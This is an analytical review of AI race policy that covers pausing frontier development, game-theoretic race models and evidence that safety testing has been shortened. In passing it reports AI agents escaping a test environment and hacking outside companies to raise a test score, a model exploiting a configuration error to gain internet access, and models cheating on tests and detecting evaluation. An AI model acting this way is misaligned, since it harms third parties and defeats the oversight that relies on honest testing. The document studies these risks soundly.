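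Wide use can also create dependence that is hard to reverse. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) argues that countries without their own AI infrastructure depend on those who control it, and that exported systems spread the exporting country's regulatory practices. In the worst case for catastrophic risk, a government discovers a serious fault in a model but cannot switch it off because the country's hospitals, tax office and power grid all rely on it.

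Narayanan and Kapoor would limit what each AI system can access, fit it with circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, and avoid relying on one supplier. Their advice about suppliers conflicts with what adoption-first governments usually want. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, the White House AI czar, as saying that America would be winning if 80 percent of the world used its technology stack. If a few American models dominated that stack, much of the world would share their weaknesses.

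### Hosted services and open weights

Governments can spread AI by promoting hosted services or open-weight models, and the two carry different risks. The provider of a hosted model can cut off attackers. It can also see the same failure occurring in many places and correct the model for everyone at once, so hosted access best fits the argument that wide use reveals faults early. But hosted access also makes customers more dependent on the provider. The provider, or a government with power over it, can withdraw the service from an entire country, and an outage or a faulty update could affect every customer at the same time.

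Open weights reduce that dependence. A hospital or power company can keep using a downloaded model if relations with the supplier's government break down, and Graylin counts cheaper deployment as another advantage of open Chinese models. But the developer also cannot stop attackers from using a model they have downloaded. When someone finds a fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

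The objection about attackers therefore applies most strongly to open weights, and the one about dependence to hosted services. Neither method offers all the safety benefits that supporters of wide adoption expect. A government could still combine them. It could, for example, promote open weights for models that testers find too limited to help with mass harm, and offer more dangerous capabilities only through hosted services that check who is using them. Klaassen and McDonald think most industrial users can make large gains with models that are close to the frontier, and tasks such as inspecting parts or scheduling deliveries don't require a model that can help design a pathogen. Combining the methods this way would therefore hinder adoption less than it might seem to.

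## The case that both strategies are dangerous without coordination

A government could take all these precautions and still suffer a disaster that began in a country that took none. Some scholars therefore think the choice between leading the frontier and spreading AI matters less than whether states and developers can agree on limits. Since the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading AI companies have thought so too. Both groups write mostly about the dangers of racing to build superintelligence and much less about adoption.

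### Three dangers of a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country that races faces three dangers: a rival could overtake it, the race could set off a war, and humans could lose control of what they build.

The simplest danger is that another country overtakes the United States. At most one country can win, and an American victory isn't guaranteed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep describing a race. American talk of a race would then have helped create the competitor that the United States feared.

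Two rivals might each expect to win a war, because governments can count missiles and aircraft but cannot easily measure the military value of an AI system. If one side seemed close to being able to find the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the other might strike before it lost its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues aren't sure that states would start a war over AI, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research would be an extreme step. They think the risk would be much greater if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves.

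Losing control of AI could threaten human survival. Besides the cuts to safety work in the frontier scenario, a race makes it harder for countries to do alignment research together. The least cautious developer could also decide the outcome for everyone. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, and people who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. Probably few of those projects could afford a frontier training run today, so fewer developers matter.

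Rendall and colleagues also reply to Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Like him, they see a danger that China would attack first. They add that his plan requires the American government to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. However, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the administration forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of what the model could do. This is some evidence that a leading country can restrain its own companies, but little evidence on whether officials would act on an alignment problem.

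### How the case for racing may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that they think anyone in favour of racing must make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Otherwise, a country could accept coming second. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to survive, since rivals that didn't might have no reason to race.

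They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in capability, which is when developers would find it hardest to keep control. A system able to defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people controlling it could overpower everyone else in their country, so a successful American project might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

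Rivals would also have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a racing state might avoid this:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat them.
- It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely to work with data centres of the necessary size.
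- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. But the race would then be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. They illustrate this with invented scores, in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use 5, 1, 3 and 0 for the same outcomes, which raises the threshold to one in three. If racing alone scored higher than mutual restraint, and racing still beat holding back against a rival that raced, the states would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each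 does better by racing whatever the other does. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much a state thinks it would gain by winning alone.

Without trust, even a government that fears superintelligence may build it. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If that government regards Chinese domination as no better than human extinction, it will build the system.

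The weakest part of this argument seems to be its assumption that states are well informed. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction would be less likely to start a war over it, but they would also see little need for an agreement. Much of the present competition is also commercial. A company can profit greatly from a better model without giving its government a decisive military advantage, so it would still have a reason to hurry even if everyone accepted the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*.

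Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that solving alignment would remove only one of five catastrophic risks. People could still use obedient AI to seize power, and states could still go to war to stop a rival from getting it. Rapid change could cause one disruption after another until society could no longer recover. Competition could also lead people to hand more and more decisions to AI until humans no longer had any real control. A country that used its whole lead for alignment research would still face these other four risks.

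### The industry asks for a way to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and warned that AI systems might eventually design and train their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic promised to help develop ways of checking that every developer had slowed down, and expected to join a pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

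Anthropic wanted the means to pause later and made no promise to stop alone, so Fortune (2026) overstated this by describing it as a call for an industrywide pause. Some observers were suspicious of the company's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that it had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing is a fair reason for caution, though a pause would delay the future models that investors would be paying for.

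On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A week later, employees of several competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,273 verified signatures by 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

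*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the statement's full text and an early count of signatures: 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The signatories made up about 4% of the three companies' combined staff but included many of their most senior researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

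The signatories write that the world "may need the option to buy time" as companies come close to automating AI research. They ask the U.S. government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". They don't ask anyone to slow down now. They say they need government help because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

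A defensible version of this argument is that one company can stop for a while but can't slow the whole frontier, because its competitors will carry on. Favaro and Clark likewise write that a pause by one laboratory could begin immediately but would mainly change which company was in front. Axios's summary, that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone, is too strong if it rules out even a short delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July breach had forced his company to pause training, and Anthropic had earlier delayed the first version of Claude.

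Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement was much too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in a similar way. thezvi replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. In September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) went further and urged the laboratories to set up an independently verifiable pacing framework without waiting for governments.

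### Objections and replies

A pause could help whoever ignores it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced more than $53 billion of investment on a path to superintelligence. Anthropic shares part of this worry, because a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

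Supporters of coordination reply that they want a joint pause, and that a country's own behaviour affects whether its rivals race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think nobody can be certain of this. That seems right, but a government could still be fairly sure, and it would then need to know what to do. In the formal model Roussel and colleagues use, a joint pause serves both countries if their fear of losing control is strong enough, but the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are closely matched. If Graylin is right that only two or three months separate the best American and Chinese models, the two countries are now in a bad position to start a pause.

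Cheating would also be hard to detect. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. The huge computing infrastructure behind frontier models also complicates monitoring, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Katzke and Futerman think the size of this infrastructure helps, because other countries can see large data centres being built. They add that checks needn't be perfect if both sides strongly prefer mutual restraint, but concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could train superintelligence across many small sites or with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers train it on widely available hardware, so an agreement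 based on watching data centres would probably work only for a limited time.

Rendall and colleagues think countries that cannot agree on limits might still share safety research. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

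Delay would also have drawbacks even if everybody complied. Advanced AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and some people would die waiting for it. Delay could also hinder safety research, because researchers need capable models to study and to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. They also argue that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if nobody can stop when a model fails, and that better models cannot greatly speed up passing laws or negotiating treaties.

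These replies support a slower pace or a temporary pause better than an indefinite pause. As a pause went on, researchers would learn less and less from the same models, while the downsides of waiting would keep growing. Favaro and Clark think a credible pause would need agreed rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

### What would happen to adoption?

Countries could limit frontier training and still let people use AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but preserve access to current, safe applications. Existing models could still be very useful. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in its first weeks with selected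 partners, and that repairing them had become the bottleneck. Favaro and Clark think progress is unlikely to stop at today's level, but if it did, they think societies would have more time to adapt than in the other futures they consider.

Katzke and Futerman also see no conflict between wide adoption and a treaty. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as Ding expects, rivals can keep up by adopting it themselves, and no country gains a decisive military advantage. They think a treaty covering AI in general would probably fail, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones. They would limit the main treaty to superintelligence projects and use separate agreements for narrower dangers, such as systems that could develop new biological weapons.

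This would leave much of the misuse risk outside the main treaty. An adoption-first government could obey every limit on frontier training and still release open-weight models that help people make weapons. A pause at the frontier also wouldn't stop people from handing more and more decisions to existing models, which is one of the five risks in *Against racing to AGI*. The case for coordination is therefore much better developed against frontier-first strategies than against adoption-first ones. To cover the release of dangerous open-weight models as well, an agreement would need to bind developers well behind the frontier, including some outside the two countries that Scher and colleagues want to lead their coalition.

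## What models of technology races say about safety

Katzke and Futerman's argument for restraint relied on invented scores for winning, losing and holding back. Other game theorists have built fuller models, in which the chance of disaster depends on the racers' choices. Nobody can measure most of the quantities in these models, so the percentages they produce are illustrations rather than forecasts. The models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

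### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is one minus the winner's safety, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

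A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the team minds the rival winning. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Let s be the leader's safety, d its lead in capability and e the enmity between them. The follower has two options:

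- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e, so this is worth s(1 − e).
- It can cut its own precautions enough to win. It must then choose a safety level just below s − d, so this is worth about s − d.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety, s, that gives the follower no reason to overtake it. At that level, the follower's two options are worth the same. Setting s − d = s(1 − e) gives s = d/e, or complete safety if the lead, d, is larger than the enmity, e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

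With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The model supports Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's view that a longer lead leaves more room for caution, but reducing enmity works just as well. A policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would not make the leader safer.

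Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when capabilities are random, for different numbers of teams and different amounts of information. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
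| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

In a model where each team chooses its level of safety once, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. If two teams can see that they are nearly level, both have a strong reason to cut precautions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms always race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses whenever it gets too far ahead of safety research. At levels in between, either pattern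 can last.

If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Secrecy can therefore be harmful in a long race, even though it helps in a race where firms decide only once. Real laboratories make new decisions every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more applicable to them.

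### When a state would choose to pause

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses to make its system safe. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a pausing state can still win and has no risk of losing control. The frontrunner's chance of winning depends on the capability gap, and racing improves either state's chances. If either state loses control, both are harmed. This harm is measured relative to the value of a safe win, so a harm of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

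Each state should pause once this cost passes a threshold, which depends on the capability gap and on what the other state does. The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust each will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these ranges for the cost of losing control:

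| World | States are level | Frontrunner is 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The 1.6 in the table is the point at which a state level with its rival gains nothing by breaking a joint pause. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 82%, but it loses control in 15% of those wins. The extra danger cancels out the extra chance of winning if losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

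Roussel and colleagues' claim that closely matched states are the most tempted to race doesn't always follow from their formulas. At a cost of 3, two evenly matched states could maintain a joint pause if they trusted each other. A state that was 0.2 behind would race, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A lead therefore makes the frontrunner more cautious but can make the laggard more reckless. In this example, the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, which is lower than the 15% when both race but higher than under a joint pause.

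*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. However, people's behaviour in a game is weak evidence about how governments behave.

A pause is easier to sustain when winning matters less. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because a state is then less sure that racing will benefit it.

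*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Cooperation becomes more stable once states think the risks of hurrying exceed the advantage of being first, although they may still race. In this model, the country that comes second still gains by adopting the winner's AI. This suggests that an adoption-first strategy could reduce racing, because a country that expected to make good use of AI built elsewhere would have less to fear from losing.

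The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* estimates how likely doom must be before a state would rather keep a joint pause than build alone. A 10% chance is enough if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter objects that leaders might value winning much more than the post assumes, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

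### Why fear of disaster might not stop a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan models two equally matched states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy takes the whole prize, but a disaster would hurt both equally. Tan also assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy anyway.

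Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster. Suppose also that the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. Deploying first is then worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. Letting the rival deploy is worth −200, because the same disaster may happen and the state gets no prize. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, although it expects to lose by doing so.

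Making the disaster worse doesn't change this choice. If it causes a loss of 10,000, deploying first is worth −1,930 and coming second is worth −2,000, so deploying first is still better by 70. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which states race at an expected loss. In this example, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5 when the loss from a disaster is 1,000, and from 12.5 to 2,512.5 when the loss is 10,000. Tan therefore expects that even a serious AI accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

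The weak point is the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If neither state deployed, both would get 0, which is much better than −130. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave each state with the same reason to go first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state that pauses makes disaster less likely. The main difference between the two models is whether one state's restraint can change the outcome. Tan's model fits the last days before a rival deploys better than the years before that. Tan accepts that the leading state could safely wait if reliable monitoring confirmed that its rival was far from deploying.

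States may also believe that they are more careful than their rivals. If a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70%, its expected gain from going first grows by another 100 in the example above. The worse the potential disaster, the more reason it then has to hurry. This is close to the argument that the more careful country should lead, but if both countries believe they are the more careful one, both have more reason to hurry.

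Tan prefers to make developers post a deposit that they would lose if they deployed without a safety certificate, and to share the prize. In this example, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to study prize-sharing among firms. Companies could share profits by contract, but it is much harder to see how states would share a military advantage.

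### Rival companies within one country

Tan, like Roussel and colleagues, treats each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters a great deal for the United States, where several companies compete at the frontier.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize. Each gets the full benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, a rule limiting research at all three would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the risk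 to 6%. If just one laboratory slowed to the same pace, the risk would fall only to 57%.

These numbers depend heavily on the inputs. When Gan starts with a 25% risk, the common rule lowers it to 4%, a much smaller reduction. But in both cases the race is more dangerous when laboratories decide separately than when they follow a common rule. This supports Amodei's proposal to bind all American developers by law.

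Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms shift resources from safety to speed as the number of competitors grows. Once there are enough competitors, firms race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm even if it had stayed out of the race. The three economists are more hopeful than Gan about what one company can do, because they expect its competitors to slow down if it credibly commits to safety. They also find that giving each firm more resources can improve safety when there are few firms, so restricting computing power isn't always the safer policy.

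### Spillovers to other actors

Most of these models assume that a developer's knowledge stays with it, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) allows ideas to spread from a leading country to a follower. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and takes 12 months to catch up, so a six-month lead could allow a pause of up to a year.

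The leader would have much less time if the follower could do more of its own research. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Computing power also keeps growing during a joint pause, so a country that cheated after two years could catch up in less than six months, leaving the other country less time to respond. In Gan's example, this makes a joint pause hard to sustain after about 19 months, though cheaper monitoring or shared safety research would let it last longer.

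Spillovers can also slow a race. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This result gives only limited support to the open releases that often go with an adoption-first strategy, because real releases come late and leave some research private, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals. The danger Gan models is misaligned AI, so the result also doesn't cover people who download an AI model and use it to cause harm.

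Misuse is largely missing from the other models too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a winner with a safety level of 1 avoids disaster, even if it then publishes an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does add misuse and proliferation to a race between states, and suggests that these risks could give the states a reason to cooperate. Overall, race models are much more informative about the dangers of a frontier-first strategy than about those of an adoption-first one.

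### Safety work that improves the product

Armstrong and colleagues' model subtracts safety directly from capability, so every precaution slows a team down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) says that states in an arms race cut alignment work to the minimum if that work slows capability growth. Some alignment work doesn't slow it. Customers want an AI agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so a company may do this work to increase its sales.

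A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose better products made up for half of the score a team loses by taking precautions, so that its score was its capability minus half its safety. By the same derivation, the leader's safety would double, from 0.2 to 0.4 with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1. If precautions didn't lower the score, the leader would choose complete safety however close its rival was. This applies only to precautions that customers value. Checking whether a model would deceive its overseers, for example, might not increase sales.

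Safety work that improves a product can also speed up the race. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes a case in which extra computing power for safety accelerates capability. Laboratories may also respond to safer technology by taking more risks. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories put more into capability research too, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4%.

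## Has competition shortened safety testing?

The race models predict that closely matched developers will cut precautions. The most direct evidence of this is that some people who test frontier models before release say they now get much less time than they used to. Their accounts are partial, and developers publish no consistent record of testing times that could confirm them. Competition probably explains a good part of the change. Most of the evidence points to competition among American companies, with China playing a less direct part.

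### How long testers get

In late July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they were getting days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Testers also often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on the number of requests. They soon reach the cap and cannot finish a large evaluation in time.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, thinks outside testers get short testing windows and poor access because companies let them in voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side". A tester who complained publicly about a rushed evaluation might not get access to the next model, which is one reason to suspect that the public record understates the problem.

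Similar complaints go back at least to April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to test its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares this with the six months that testers had for GPT-4 in 2023. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as a model helping with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and that it used automated tools and tested nearly final models.

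The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the decline. In a report published through the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said it gave more than 100 outside testers access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before release. Testers who start on early versions can learn a lot before the final version exists, so a short test of the final version doesn't necessarily mean little testing overall. But a fault can enter late in training, after most of the testing is over.

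Testers face other problems besides haste. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one hacking test would require his team to buy details of unpublished software flaws. These can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Models have also begun to cheat on tests and to detect when they are being tested. With more time, testers could run larger evaluations, but they still wouldn't learn how a model behaves when it doesn't detect any monitoring.

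### Weaker promises

Written commitments are easier to check than testing times. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which says which dangerous abilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published grades for nine companies. The institute's seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached a danger threshold, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

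Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades deserve less weight than the finding that four companies changed their commitments about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions. The reviewers relied largely on public documents and a survey, which none of the three failing companies answered. The panel also included several prominent researchers who were already very worried about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers build their own safety controls.

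Stelling, Murray and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so gaps in known safety methods don't fully explain the low scores. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The scores measure what companies promise, and a company could be more careful in practice than on paper.

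Several of the frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already available. But when every company measures its risk against the others, the least careful company can lower the standard for all.

The three leading American developers have each tied their precautions to what their rivals do:

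- Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It promises to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.
- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
- Anthropic's current policy is to delay dangerous work until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead. This puts the idea of spending a lead into company policy, but it offers little protection when rivals are level.

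DeepSeek's new policy works in a similar way. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes three tiers of review that the company announced on 3 December. A model is in the lowest tier if it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in a given area of risk, and in the highest if it matches the best closed models. As other companies' models improve, a DeepSeek model can therefore drop from the highest tier to the lowest without becoming less capable. It would still have to pass safety evaluations, but it would face less scrutiny than under a fixed threshold.

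These clauses are the clearest sign that competition affects safety policy, because the companies refer to their rivals in them. They are weaker evidence that competition has shortened testing, since a company may never invoke them.

### Harm before release

Even a long test just before release would come too late to catch some of the worst dangers. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. Many of these tasks involve writing and running code, so a model that has learned to break into computers can do so during training. Employees may then use the finished model on company systems before the public can. During this period, thieves can steal the weights, and a model that helps build its successor may pass on its faults.

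Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". OpenAI's breach of the AI company Hugging Face, for example, happened during a safety test. A longer window before release wouldn't have prevented it, and could do some harm if employees were using a dangerous model on company systems while outsiders finished testing it.

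OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly deals with this problem by setting two thresholds. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must reduce the risks sufficiently before release. If it reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In hacking, Critical means that a model given only a general goal can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice.

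This works only if the company notices in time that a model is close to the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September, so any extra testing before the release lasted weeks rather than months.

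Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Two weeks is short, but the rule applies whether or not the company ever releases the model. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access like that of employees. These evaluators could watch for problems throughout development, which a tester with a few days and a shared connection cannot do. METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is another example of outside scrutiny that didn't depend on a release date.

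### Pauses and delays

The strongest evidence against a simple race to the bottom is that OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped or delayed important work.

| Period | What the company stopped or delayed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run remained on hold | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical hacking ability |
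| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic: the start of pretraining for its next model, by at least six weeks | Time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from stricter security.

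OpenAI was under commercial pressure when it paused training. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reported that investors were disappointed with its growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. The pause is further evidence that one company can stop for a while on its own. However, Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. Customers would therefore notice little at first.

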